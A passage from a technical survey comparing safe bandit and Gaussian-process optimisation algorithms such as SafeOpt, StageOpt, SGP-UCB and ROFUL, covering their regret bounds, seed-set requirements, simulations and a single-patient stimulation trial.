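
Both original simulations had a positive gap, so neither tested the case where the T^(2/3) bound matters most. Moradipari and colleagues included a two-dimensional problem in which the best action lay exactly on the limit. Their algorithm, which has no separate exploration phase, outperformed Safe-LUCB on that problem. Unlike in Safe-LUCB's original problem, the constraint had its own unknown vector and the algorithms could measure it. All these tests used artificial data and correct linear models.

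## How does exploring first and then acting optimistically compare with SafeOpt?

Exploring first works well if the seed set is large and varied, or if the constraint has a simple form such as a linear function. SafeOpt can start from a single safe action, but it may spend many trials on actions with poor rewards, and it can miss safe regions beyond an unsafe gap. A third design, StageOpt, first expands the safe set step by step, as SafeOpt does, and then acts optimistically.

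### SGP-UCB

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis carried Safe-LUCB's two phases over to Gaussian processes in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020). Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, follows SafeOpt's sign convention. It maximises a reward f(x), and every action must satisfy g(x) ≥ h. Each trial returns noisy measurements of both f and g, whereas Safe-LUCB has to infer safety from the loss. The algorithm has two phases:

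- In rounds 1 to T′, it picks actions at random from the seed set and records both measurements.
- From round T′ + 1 onwards, it certifies every action whose GP lower bound on g is at least h. It then plays the certified action with the highest upper bound on f.

The second phase uses the same optimistic rule as Safe-UCB, which can get stuck because it never tests actions just to certify others as safe. The exploration phase is supposed to prevent this by collecting enough data to certify the best action before the second phase begins. It samples only from the seed set, even if early results would already certify actions outside it. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) therefore describes the method as expanding the safe set in one shot.

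SGP-UCB needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a bound on the RKHS norm. Instead, it assumes that f and g are random draws from GPs with known kernels. This allows a simple choice of β for a set D of |D| actions:

βₜ = 2 log(2|D|t²π² / (6δ)).

With 100 actions, δ = 0.01 and t = 500, the confidence intervals extend about 6.8 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Unlike in SafeOpt's theorem, δ here is a failure probability averaged over both the possible functions and the noise, so the violation rate for an unusually difficult function may exceed δ.

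### The margin ε

SGP-UCB measures its regret against the best action that is safe with some slack. Let x⋆ be the action with the highest reward among those with g(x) ≥ h + ε, where the user chooses the margin ε. By the same argument as for Safe-LUCB, SGP-UCB certifies x⋆ once its confidence interval for g(x⋆) is no wider than ε:

2√βₜ σₜ₋₁(x⋆) ≤ ε.

Here σₜ₋₁ is the GP's standard deviation for g, and ε takes the place of the safety gap Δ. Unlike Δ, ε is always known because the user sets it. A larger ε makes x⋆ easier to certify but can also exclude better actions from the comparison.

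For example, suppose the best safe action lies exactly on the limit and has a reward of 1, while the best action with a slack of 0.1 has a reward of 0.95. With ε = 0.1, SGP-UCB's regret is measured against the second action, so the algorithm could have low regret and still lose 0.05 per round compared with the best safe action, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Safe-LUCB's T^(2/3) bound for a zero gap grows faster than √T, but it measures regret against the best safe action. The two bounds therefore can't be ranked by their growth rates alone.

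### The regret bound

The length of the exploration phase depends on how well the seed actions cover the constraint's features. A kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), with k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), and g is a weighted sum of these features. For a linear kernel, they are just the coordinates of x. Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the seed set. If the number of features, m, is finite and T′ is at least (8/λ₋) log(m/δ), then with high probability the variance of g at every action is at most

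2σ² / (2σ² + λ₋T′)

after the exploration phase, where σ² is the noise variance. Combining this with the condition for certifying x⋆ gives the required length

T′ = 8σ²β_T / (λ₋ε²),

or the minimum (8/λ₋) log(m/δ) if that is larger. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the cumulative regret then satisfies

R_T ≤ BT′ + √(C₁Tβ_Tγ_T).

Here B is an upper bound on the difference in reward between any two actions, γ is the information gain for the reward, and C₁ is the constant from SafeOpt's theorem. The first term bounds the regret from exploration, and the second is the usual regret bound for GP-UCB. With a fixed number of features, T′ grows only like log T, so the second term dominates in long runs, as it does for Safe-LUCB with a known positive gap.

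The bound is very loose for short runs. For kernels other than the squared exponential, the proof uses B = 2√(2 log(2|D|))/δ, which is about 650 for 100 actions and δ = 0.01. A standard Gaussian tail bound would give about 9. The proof's value is so much larger because it comes from Markov's inequality, which doesn't account for how quickly Gaussian tails fall.

### Why the seed set must be rich

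Random trials reduce uncertainty only about the features that vary among the seed actions. If λ₋ is zero, some combination of features remains unmeasured no matter how long the exploration phase lasts. A linear constraint with d parameters therefore needs at least d seed actions with linearly independent feature vectors.

Independence is only a minimum requirement. Suppose a linear constraint has two parameters, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε is 0.1. With 100 actions, δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the formula gives the following results for two seed sets:

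- The seeds (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) have λ₋ = 0.125, so T′ is about 4,900.
- The seeds (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.05) have λ₋ of about 0.0006, so T′ is about 976,000, almost the whole run.

The seeds in the second pair are independent but point in nearly the same direction, so each trial provides very little information about the second parameter.

A squared exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so λ₋ can't be positive for the full list. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* replaces the list with a finite approximation whose error must shrink as the run gets longer. One efficient approximation needs on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d features, and the seed set must contain at least that many independent actions. The table compares the requirements for T = 500 and ε = 0.01. The last column omits constant factors, so it only indicates how fast the requirement grows.

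| Parameters | Linear constraint | Quadratic constraint | Squared exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 160 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 6 | 28 | 23 million |

A large seed set still doesn't ensure a short exploration phase. The eigenvalues for D features add up to at most about 1, so the smallest, λ₋, is at most about 1/D. It is usually much smaller because many features capture fine detail that barely varies across the seeds. A longer run needs a finer approximation with more features, which lowers λ₋ further. The theorem assumes that the run is longer than T′, but doesn't show that sufficiently long runs meet this condition for the squared exponential kernel.

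This approach can't work with some kernels. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) gives the example of a Matérn kernel and a function that is zero throughout a large seed set. Outside that set, the function may have bumps in either direction, some safe and some unsafe. A Matérn kernel permits bumps that are exactly zero outside a small region, so trials inside the seed set provide no information about them. A linear or polynomial function can't behave like this, because its values at a few well-chosen actions determine it everywhere. The squared exponential kernel, an intermediate case, also excludes such bumps, so the approach may be feasible with it, but the details are complicated.

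Amani and colleagues later reduced the seed requirement for some problems with many parameters. In the shorter published version of their paper, they consider constraints that are sums of functions, each depending on a separate small group of parameters. The number of seeds then depends on the size of the largest group instead of the total number of parameters. If six parameters split into groups of one, two and three, the rough figure in the table falls from 23 million to 2,600. In a simulation with these groups, the algorithm had lower regret when it used the additive structure.

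### StageOpt: expand deliberately, then optimise

StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, also has two phases, but the first moves outwards from the seed set. This phase certifies actions with SafeOpt's Lipschitz test and always tries the expander with the widest safety interval, ignoring potential maximisers. When all expander intervals are narrower than a tolerance ε, or after a fixed number of rounds, StageOpt switches to GP-UCB within the certified set.

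In the earlier example where the optimistic rule kept playing A, StageOpt would test B until it had certified C, then move to C in its second stage. If A and B were both seeds, SGP-UCB would try them at random for a fixed period, then move to C only if the GP's lower bound at C had risen above the threshold.

Because its stages are separate, StageOpt, unlike SafeOpt, never has to compare reward and safety intervals that have different scales. A clinician could also ask only about comfort during the first stage and measure the treatment's benefit later. The second stage can use an optimiser other than GP-UCB, such as one that learns from which of two settings a patient prefers.

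The bound on the expansion stage has the same form as SafeOpt's sample bound, including the dependence on the size of the reachable set. The number of further rounds needed to find an action within a tolerance ζ of the best one depends on the norm bound, the noise and the information gain, but not on the size of the safe set. However, the expansion stage may explore regions where the reward is poor, because it ignores reward.

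#### Tests against SafeOpt

The StageOpt paper compares the two methods on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid. The researchers drew 30 combinations of reward and safety functions and started from ten random safe seeds for each, with 100 trials per run. StageOpt ended its first stage when the safe set had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest. The tests covered one safety function, three safety functions, and one safety function with preferences instead of numerical rewards.

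StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good action sooner, but the two performed similarly with one safety function and numerical rewards. The tests measured the best reward found so far, so they don't show which method had lower cumulative regret.

The safety functions had only a tenth of the amplitude of the reward function. This may have favoured StageOpt, because the reward intervals would tend to be the widest and would dominate SafeOpt's choices unless the researchers rescaled them. A third method, constrained expected improvement, did much worse. It normally limits the risk of each trial separately, so the researchers allowed only a 0.1% risk per trial to limit the total risk over 100 trials to 10%, which made the method too cautious to find the best action.

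#### A clinical trial with one patient

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal stimulation, delivered through a 32-channel electrode, for a tetraplegic patient who was relearning to grip. The patient completed 564 trials over ten weeks. A version of StageOpt that learns from preferences chose the electrode patterns, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

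The algorithm tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, a curve fitted to the results rose above the physicians' own best choice.

This is evidence that the method is practical with a human patient, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. There was only one patient and no parallel run with SafeOpt. The model also assumed that the patient's condition and response to stimulation stayed the same for ten weeks, so it didn't account for recovery or practice, which could explain part of the improvement.

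### Can choosing the most uncertain action cause linear regret?

Amani and colleagues criticise the rule of always trying the most uncertain action, because it is not designed to collect high rewards. Their example uses a linear reward and a safe set that is already known. The set contains the basis vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

Suppose there are three such actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. After nᵢ trials of eᵢ, the variance of its estimated reward is

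σ² / (σ² + nᵢ).

The least-tried action has the largest variance, so the rule rotates through the three actions forever. Every three rounds add 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to the regret. After 3,000 rounds the total is 1,500, and it keeps growing at the same rate even though the algorithm identified the best action long before.

This shows why uncertainty alone is a poor guide to reward, but SafeOpt applies the rule only to expanders and potential maximisers. A fully known safe set has no expanders. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the confidence multiplier is 5, SafeOpt would rule out e₃ after about two trials of each action and e₂ after about five. It would then play e₁ in every round.

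More generally, a potential maximiser's upper bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, so its reward is at most two interval widths below the best. SafeOpt tries the action with the widest interval, which shrinks these widths as it learns. When there are no expanders, SafeOpt's cumulative regret grows at most like √(Tβγ), as GP-UCB's does.

Expanders can still cause linear regret over a run of any chosen length. In the seven-action example, action 1 would need a value of 0.5 to certify action 1.5. Suppose we raise action 1's value from 0.4 to 0.499 and change action 1.5's value to 0. Action 1 still can't certify its neighbour, but SafeOpt must measure action 1 very accurately to establish this. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a fixed multiplier of 5, this takes about 250,000 trials if each trial gives information only about the action tried.

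SafeOpt would alternate between action 1 and the best reachable action, whose reward is 1. Its regret would grow by about 0.25 per round for 500,000 rounds, to a total of about 125,000. A value closer to 0.5 would prolong this. An optimistic algorithm restricted to the same three certified actions would soon stop choosing action 1, but it would also stop trying to certify anything beyond it.

In a simulation with 20 linear problems, SafeOpt had much higher average regret than SGP-UCB, measured against the best action in the whole safe set. Regret against this benchmark can also grow linearly if the best action lies outside SafeOpt's reachable set, because SafeOpt then loses a constant amount per round even when it always plays the best action it can reach.

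SafeOpt can be defended on the grounds that it aims to identify a good action, whatever the reward along the way. Amani and colleagues accept this, noting SafeOpt was "not designed for regret minimization". In reinforcement learning, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues that earlier work lacks cumulative guarantees because it uses a separate expansion phase that ignores reward.

### The four methods compared

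All four methods guarantee safe actions in every round with high probability if their assumptions hold. The table uses the original version of SafeOpt, where one function measures both reward and safety.

| | SafeOpt | StageOpt | Safe-LUCB | SGP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Identify a near-best action | Expand the safe set, then find a near-best action | Low cumulative regret | Low cumulative regret |
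| Main assumptions | Known kernel, norm bound and Lipschitz constant | Known kernels, norm bounds and Lipschitz constants for safety | Linear loss and constraint with the same unknown vector, whose length has a known bound | Reward and constraint drawn from GPs with known kernels |
| Seed needed | At least one safe action | At least one safe action | A region around zero, calculated from the bound on the vector's length | Enough independent actions to cover the constraint's features |
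| What is observed | Noisy reward | Noisy reward or preferences, and noisy safety values | Noisy loss only | Noisy reward and constraint value |
| Benchmark | Best action in the ε-reachable set | Best action in the expanded safe set | Best safe action | Best action with a slack of at least ε |
| Performance guarantee | Within ε of the benchmark after a bounded number of rounds | Within ζ of the benchmark after both stages | Regret of order √T with a known positive gap, otherwise T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms | Regret of at most BT′ + √(C₁Tβγ) |

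SGP-UCB's benchmark is usually at least as demanding as SafeOpt's. Any action that SafeOpt can newly certify with accuracy ε has a slack of at least ε, so it also belongs to SGP-UCB's comparison set. That set may also include actions that SafeOpt can't reach, because an action with plenty of slack may lie beyond an unsafe region. SGP-UCB can certify such an action without a connected path if the GP's bounds allow it.

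The performance bounds don't show which method needs fewer trials in practice. Losalka and Scarlett (2022) point out that a simple procedure would have a better sample bound than SafeOpt's. It tries every certified action until its value is known to within ε/2, uses the Lipschitz constant to certify more, and repeats this for the new actions. It needs on the order of |D|/ε² trials, up to logarithmic factors, without SafeOpt's additional factor βγ. They argue that about L/ε² trials should be enough on a very fine one-dimensional grid, since one accurate measurement can certify a whole neighbourhood. SafeOpt may do much better than its bound, but the bound alone doesn't justify its more complicated selection rule.

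### The head-to-head simulations

Amani and colleagues compared SGP-UCB with StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt with separate reward and safety functions. They drew 100 actions at random from a disc and generated the reward and constraint with squared exponential kernels. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and the results are averages over 30 realisations. All the methods started from the same seed set, and the researchers measured regret per round for three ranges of seed-set size:

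- With 1 to 10 seeds, SGP-UCB performed poorly because its random trials revealed too little about the constraint elsewhere.
- With 11 to 20 seeds, StageOpt did better than SGP-UCB on average. Its expansion stage could leave the seed set, while SGP-UCB still had too little information to certify the best action.
- With 21 to 25 seeds, SGP-UCB outperformed both StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC.

A version of SGP-UCB without an exploration phase had almost linear regret in all three ranges, because it never expanded the safe set properly. The exploration phase helped, but it didn't make up for a small seed set. In the range where SGP-UCB did best, more than a fifth of all actions were known to be safe from the start, which would be unusual for a new patient or an unfamiliar machine.

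The benchmark for regret also favoured SGP-UCB. Regret was measured against the best action anywhere in the action set with a slack of at least ε = 0.01. In the comparison with the largest seed sets, this action lay outside the sets that StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC could reach, so their regret had to keep growing. Measuring their regret against the best action they could reach would have tested how efficiently they do what they are designed to do.

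The methods also certified actions differently. SGP-UCB used the GP's lower bound at each action, while the methods it was compared with used the Lipschitz test from their original theorems. The experiments by Berkenkamp and colleagues and the original StageOpt experiments used only the GP. Amani and colleagues chose the Lipschitz test because the compared methods' theoretical guarantees depend on the reachable set, and they calculated the Lipschitz constant numerically to make the comparison fair. However, the results still combine the effects of exploration and certification. Losalka and Scarlett avoided the Lipschitz test for SafeOpt in their 2022 experiments because it can make the algorithm too cautious when the constant is too high.

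The researchers set the phase lengths by hand. SGP-UCB and StageOpt ended their first phase once the safe set had not grown for at least 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds. With the test's noise level and ε = 0.01, the theoretical formula for the squared exponential kernel requires at least 73,000 exploration rounds, even if λ₋ had its highest conceivable value of 1. By the rough count in the earlier table, the theorem would also require about 160 seeds, more than the 100 actions available.

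The success of SGP-UCB with 21 to 25 seeds is therefore empirical and doesn't test its regret bound. Amani and colleagues suggest that choosing the most uncertain seed in each exploration round, rather than a random one, could speed up learning about the constraint, but they had no theoretical analysis of this version. They also say it is "not clear whether it is the best to apply" SGP-UCB in practice, and call for comparisons on data from real applications.

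## Is a separate exploration phase necessary?

In linear problems, an algorithm does not need a separate exploration phase if it can measure the constraint and scale actions down. Under these conditions, several later methods achieve regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the best action lies exactly on the safety limit and the user does not know the safety gap. These results do not improve the T^(2/3) bound for Safe-LUCB's original problem, where the algorithm observes only the loss.

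Hutchinson and colleagues state the newer model in a simple form. Each action x has length at most 1 and an expected reward θᵀx, which the algorithm tries to maximise. The expected cost aᵀx must not exceed a known positive limit b in any round. The vectors θ and a are unknown, and each round returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost. The action set must be star-convex, meaning here that it contains the whole line segment from zero to each of its actions. Every convex set that contains zero qualifies, and so does a set of separate line segments that start at zero, such as a list of electrode patterns that a clinician can use at any strength up to a maximum.

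### Why a larger bonus can replace exploration

Optimism alone can fail because the best safe action x⋆ may not be certified as safe yet, and the optimistic reward estimate of every certified action may be lower than the true reward of x⋆. Multiplying the uncertainty bonus in the reward estimate by a fixed factor κ corrects this.

Let w(x) = βₜ‖x‖* be the uncertainty about action x. It applies to both reward and cost, because each trial measures both at the same action. The algorithm certifies x if its estimated cost plus w(x) is at most b. Among the certified actions, it plays the one with the highest value of

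θ̂ₜᵀx + κw(x),

where θ̂ₜ is the estimate of θ.

As in Safe-LUCB's analysis with a zero gap, the worst-case cost of x⋆ is at most two margins above the limit, so the algorithm can always certify the shortened copy αx⋆ with

α = b / (b + 2w(x⋆)).

The reward estimate for x⋆ can be too low by w(x⋆). With the enlarged bonus, the value of the shortened copy is still at least

α(θᵀx⋆ + (κ − 1)w(x⋆)).

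This is at least θᵀx⋆, the true reward of the best action, if

(κ − 1)w(x⋆) ≥ (1/α − 1)θᵀx⋆ = 2w(x⋆)θᵀx⋆/b.

The uncertainty w(x⋆) cancels, which leaves κ ≥ 1 + 2θᵀx⋆/b. If S is a known bound on the length of θ, no reward exceeds S, so κ = 1 + 2S/b is always large enough.

For example, suppose b = 0.5, S = 1, the best reward is 0.8 and w(x⋆) is 0.1. Then α is about 0.71, and the shortened copy has a reward of 0.57. With an ordinary bonus, its optimistic value could be as low as 0.57, so the algorithm might prefer a worse action. Here κ is 5, which raises the optimistic value to at least 0.86.

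Safe-LUCB's proof needs random trials to reduce the uncertainty about the constraint at x⋆. The newer model needs no separate exploration phase because the loss from shortening x⋆ and the extra bonus both depend on this same uncertainty. The bonus is therefore enough to cancel the loss however large the uncertainty is.

Trying the shortened copy also provides information about x⋆, because both point in the same direction. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the optimistic rule got stuck because B's reward did not reflect its value for certifying C. Here, the action that leads to x⋆ is a shortened copy of it, so it earns a share of its reward.

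The larger bonus makes the algorithm try more actions that turn out to be poor. The regret in each round is at most (1 + κ)w(xₜ), and adding this up gives

R_T ≤ (1 + κ)β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

With S = 1, the factor κ is 3 when b = 1 and 21 when b = 0.1, so a tight limit still makes the bound much larger.

### Safe linear Thompson sampling

Moradipari and colleagues used the shortened-copy argument in Safe-LTS, a safe version of linear Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic maximum with a random draw. In each round, Safe-LTS draws a vector near the estimate of θ, spreading the draws more widely in poorly explored directions. It then plays the certified action that would have the highest reward if the drawn vector were θ. For a convex action set, choosing this action is a convex problem, so the algorithm avoids the hard optimisation in Safe-LUCB.

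Safety requires a wider distribution than usual, and in the notation above it is enough to multiply the standard deviation of a Gaussian draw by 1 + 2S/b. The draw then has a probability of about 16% of raising the estimated reward of x⋆ by at least one widened standard deviation. When this happens, the shortened copy looks at least as good as x⋆ really is. The proof shows that these optimistic rounds occur often enough to keep the regret at order d^(3/2)√T. This is a factor of √d worse than the bounds for the optimistic methods, as is usual for linear Thompson sampling.

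The required width stays the same throughout the run, even though the certified safe set approximates the true one better over time. Moradipari and colleagues therefore also tried steadily reducing the width. This lowered the regret in their simulations, but their proof does not cover a shrinking width.

They also simulated an optimistic method that enlarged its confidence ellipsoid by the same factor. It did better than Safe-LTS on many random problems, but on one problem with a limit of only 0.0615 its regret grew almost linearly. This is consistent with the √T bound above, which is very loose for this problem. After 100,000 rounds the bound allows a regret of nearly 100,000, even if S is the exact length of θ. Playing zero in every round would give a regret of about 35,000, so a √T guarantee can be uninformative for a run of realistic length.

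### The optimistic-pessimistic method

The fixed factor for optimistic methods comes from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020). Its algorithm, OPLB ("optimistic pessimistic linear bandit"), starts from one safe action x₀ with a known cost c₀ below the limit τ. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. OPLB multiplies the reward bonus by 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), and its regret is of order d√T/(τ − c₀).

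However, OPLB solves an easier problem than Safe-LUCB. In each round it chooses a probability distribution over actions, and only the expected cost must stay below the limit. OPLB can therefore play an action half the time and x₀ otherwise, instead of halving the action. This works even for a list of unrelated actions, but the cost can exceed the limit in individual rounds. In one of the paper's simulations, the limit was 0.2 and the safe action had zero cost. The rule would allow an action with a cost of 0.4 to be played in half of the rounds, which would be unacceptable if the cost were a patient's pain.

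In their 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues restored round-wise safety with a related algorithm, LC-LUCB ("linear constraint linear UCB"). It requires an action set that is star-convex around x₀, so that the algorithm can move gradually from x₀ towards any other action. If r₀ is the reward of x₀, it is enough to enlarge the bonus by

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

With a slack of 0.2 at the safe action, this factor is 6 if r₀ is 0.5 and 2 if r₀ is 0.9, so a user who already has a good safe action needs less additional exploration. The difficulty depends on the starting action, whereas Safe-LUCB's bound depends on how close the best action is to the limit.

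If the user doesn't know r₀ and c₀, LC-LUCB first repeats x₀ to estimate them. This reintroduces a short initial phase, but the phase uses no random actions and adds regret that grows only as log T.

### ROFUL: choosing a direction first

A fixed factor has to allow for the worst case throughout the run. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid it with ROFUL ("restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits"). If the best reward is positive, the best safe action is as long as the action set and the constraint allow, because lengthening an action with a positive reward increases that reward. ROFUL therefore concentrates on finding the right direction:

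1. It lists every action that might be safe, meaning that its estimated cost minus w(x) is at most b.
2. It finds the action in this list with the highest value of θ̂ₜᵀx + w(x).
3. It shortens this action until it is certified, then plays it.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the action from the second step has an estimated cost of 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Its cost may be as low as 0.35, so it belongs on the list, but it may also be as high as 0.55, so ROFUL multiplies the action by 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If later trials reduce the uncertainty to 0.03 and leave the estimate unchanged, the worst case falls to 0.48, and ROFUL can play the action at full length.

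With probability at least 1 − δ, every action is safe and the regret satisfies

R_T ≤ 2 (‖θ‖ + S_a)/b · β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

where S_a is a known bound on the length of a. The fixed-factor bound has 2(b + S)/b in place of the first factor. The table compares the two factors for S = S_a = 1 and a true reward vector of length 0.5.

| Limit b | ROFUL | Fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
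| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 12 |

Hutchinson and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of 30 random problems, each with ten possible directions. When b was between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than the fixed-factor method. When b was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but the fixed-factor method's results varied less. These results match the pattern in the bounds, although 30 artificial problems per range are too few to recommend one method generally.

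If the best direction clearly beats all the others, the number of rounds in which ROFUL chooses a wrong direction grows only like log² T. A variant that is given the size of this reward gap runs ROFUL until one direction stands out, then adjusts only the length. The main √T term in its bound no longer depends on the number of dimensions. This improvement again requires a known gap and a separate first stage, but the gap is in reward instead of safety.

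The researchers also developed Safe-PE for action sets made of separate spokes. It eliminates poor directions in phases, and its regret bound grows more slowly, like √(dT) instead of d√T. However, ROFUL performed better in a simulation with ten spokes.

### Does this solve the T^(2/3) problem?

The newer methods solve it only when the algorithm can measure the constraint. In Safe-LUCB's original problem, the uncertainty about the loss of x is βₜ‖x‖*, but the safety margin is βₜ‖Bx‖*, so the two terms no longer cancel in the derivation above.

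The earlier example in which B swaps the two coordinates shows how far apart ‖x⋆‖* and ‖Bx⋆‖* can be. The best action was (1, 0.3), so Bx⋆ is (0.3, 1). Suppose the algorithm tries the half-length action (0.5, 0.15) 1,000 times, with λ = 1. Then ‖x⋆‖* falls to about 0.06, but ‖Bx⋆‖* is still about 0.87. The algorithm can now estimate the best action's loss quite accurately, but it has little information about that action's safety. No fixed factor can make up for this, because further trials in the same direction would shrink the bonus and leave the safety margin almost unchanged. If each trial also measured the constraint, the same 1,000 trials would reduce both uncertainties.

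The cancellation does work for some matrices. Moradipari et al. and Pacchiano et al. both give the example of an identity matrix and a convex action set. Both maximise a reward, so the constraint in this example is an upper limit on the reward itself. Safe-LUCB minimises a loss instead, so the same example has B = −I. The lengths ‖Bx‖* and ‖x‖* are then equal, and the algorithms achieve √T regret even if the best action lies on the limit.

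An appendix to *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) gives a later method for the original problem. It also avoids a separate exploration phase, but it needs a known positive safety gap. The method acts optimistically when the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix is at least (2Lβₜ‖B‖/Δ)², where L is again the greatest length of any action. Otherwise, it plays a random action from the initial safe region. These random trials are spread over the run as needed, and their number grows only like log T. The regret is of order √T, as for Safe-LUCB with a known gap. The paper does not cover the zero-gap case.

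None of these papers improves the T^(2/3) bound for a general matrix B or proves that the rate is unavoidable. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) cites a T^(2/3) bound by Chaudhary and Kalathil for the related problem of optimising time-varying convex costs under unknown linear constraints.

Exploration phases are also still used when the goal is to identify the best action. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) considers a telecommunications company that tests power settings for its base stations while maintaining a minimum quality of service. The algorithm is given how far it must scale down the actions to make them all safe. It samples these small actions uniformly until it can certify the best safe action, and only then focuses on distinguishing the leading candidates. The exploration phase adds a separate term to the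 number of samples required, but the paper does not show that every safe method needs these extra samples.

### When safety makes low regret impossible

Some problems are impossible for any algorithm that must be safe in every round. If the treatments are unrelated and only one is known to be safe, such an algorithm can never try another, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. If the best safe treatment has a reward 0.3 higher than the known one, the regret is 300 after 1,000 rounds and 3,000 after 10,000. A separate exploration phase would not help, because the only treatment it could use gives no information about the others.

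The weaker limit on expected cost makes learning possible even here, but a small slack at the safe action is still expensive. For K unrelated actions, the 2020 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

max(√(KT), 1/(τ − c₀)²).

The paper's algorithm for this case achieves regret of order √(KT)/(τ − c₀). With K = 4 actions, T = 1,000,000 rounds and a slack τ − c₀ of 0.05, the lower bound is about 2,000 and the upper bound about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best achievable regret could lie anywhere between them.

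Safety can also force linear regret if each experiment uses up part of a limited margin. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the example of a device that may be healthy or worn. A command of strength u earns a reward of u. On a worn device it also uses θu² of a fixed thermal reserve, while a healthy device can run at full strength indefinitely. The controller sees a noisy signal that depends on the wear.

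Suppose the reserve is 4, θ is 0.5 for a worn device, the noise variance is 1, and the maximum command is 1. Until the controller has ruled out wear, the squares of its commands may add up to at most 4/0.5 = 8. Over 1,000 rounds, this limits the total reward to √(8 × 1,000), or about 89, whereas a controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000.

The same limit of 8 also means that the controller's observations can provide at most one nat of information (the unit obtained with natural logarithms) about whether the device is worn. Keeping the risk of a wrong decision below 1/T² requires about 2 log T nats, or 14 for 1,000 rounds. Waiting longer widens this gap, because only the required information grows. In long runs, the regret on a healthy device is at least about 18% of the difference between the two rewards.

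This result doesn't apply to safe linear bandits because a small safe action doesn't use anything up, so an algorithm can repeat it until it has enough information. Saligrama proves that regret of order √(T log T) is achievable when safe experiments are repeatable, remain informative and return the system to a common state. In one example, braking as hard as possible is the safest action for a vehicle and also provides information about its brakes.

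### Gaussian processes without a random first phase

The shortened-copy argument does not directly apply to Gaussian processes, because halving an action does not always halve its cost. In SafeOpt's seven-action example, the best action is 3, but half of it, 1.5, is unsafe.

Monotone constraints provide a partial substitute. In their 2024 work on no-regret safe Bayesian optimisation, Losalka and Scarlett divide each action into a variable s and the remaining settings x, and assume that the safety function is monotone in s. The reward can have any shape that the kernel allows. They prove that cumulative regret can then grow more slowly than T, without the random sampling of a large seed set that SGP-UCB needs. For instance, if s is the strength of a stimulation pulse and a weaker pulse is never less safe, then weakening a safe pulse with x fixed always keeps it safe, so there are no unsafe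 gaps like the one at action 1.5 along the way.

Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) also extend the optimistic-pessimistic idea to other nonlinear functions. Their regret bound depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of actions can keep producing results that could not be predicted from the earlier ones. But this extension limits only the expected cost of a distribution over actions, so it does not provide the round-by-round safety of SafeOpt or SGP-UCB.

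### Limits on the realised cost

All the guarantees so far concern an action's expected cost, but a patient experiences the realised cost, which also includes random variation. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) places the limit on the realised cost instead.

In their model, the algorithm sees a patient's characteristics X and chooses a dose α between 0 and 1. A known increasing function g(α) multiplies the reward, the cost and the noise in both. If the expected cost at full dose is m and the noise has size κ₂, the realised cost stays below the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

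g(α)(m + κ₂√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose τ = 1, m = 0.8, κ₂ = 0.3 and g(α) = α. A limit on expected cost would permit the full dose, but with Gaussian noise the realised cost would then exceed the limit about 25% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the condition above reduces the dose to 0.65 and keeps each patient's risk to at most 5%. If we bound the risk of any violation among 1,000 patients by the sum of their individual risks, keeping that sum to at most 5% requires δ = 0.00005, which lowers the dose to 0.47.

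The algorithm estimates m from earlier patients, then uses a pessimistic estimate of it in the safety condition and an optimistic estimate of the reward. It needs no separate exploration phase and achieves regret of order d√T, measured against the best dose that meets the same stricter condition. The user also does not have to supply a safe action, because a zero dose is always safe, and known bounds on the patients' characteristics and the unknown vectors give a range of small doses that are safe from the start.

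Whether the algorithm can skip a separate exploration phase depends heavily on the noise model. Because the noise shrinks with the dose, dividing each result by g(α) gives equally informative measurements at every positive dose, so the algorithm can learn from tiny, safe doses. Noise from a measuring instrument would not shrink with the dose. At one per cent of the full effect, dividing by g(α) would make this noise 100 times as large, and learning from small doses would be much slower.

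In experiments on artificial and real data, the method had substantially fewer violations than methods that limit the expected cost. This is unsurprising, because those methods are not designed to control the random part of the cost.
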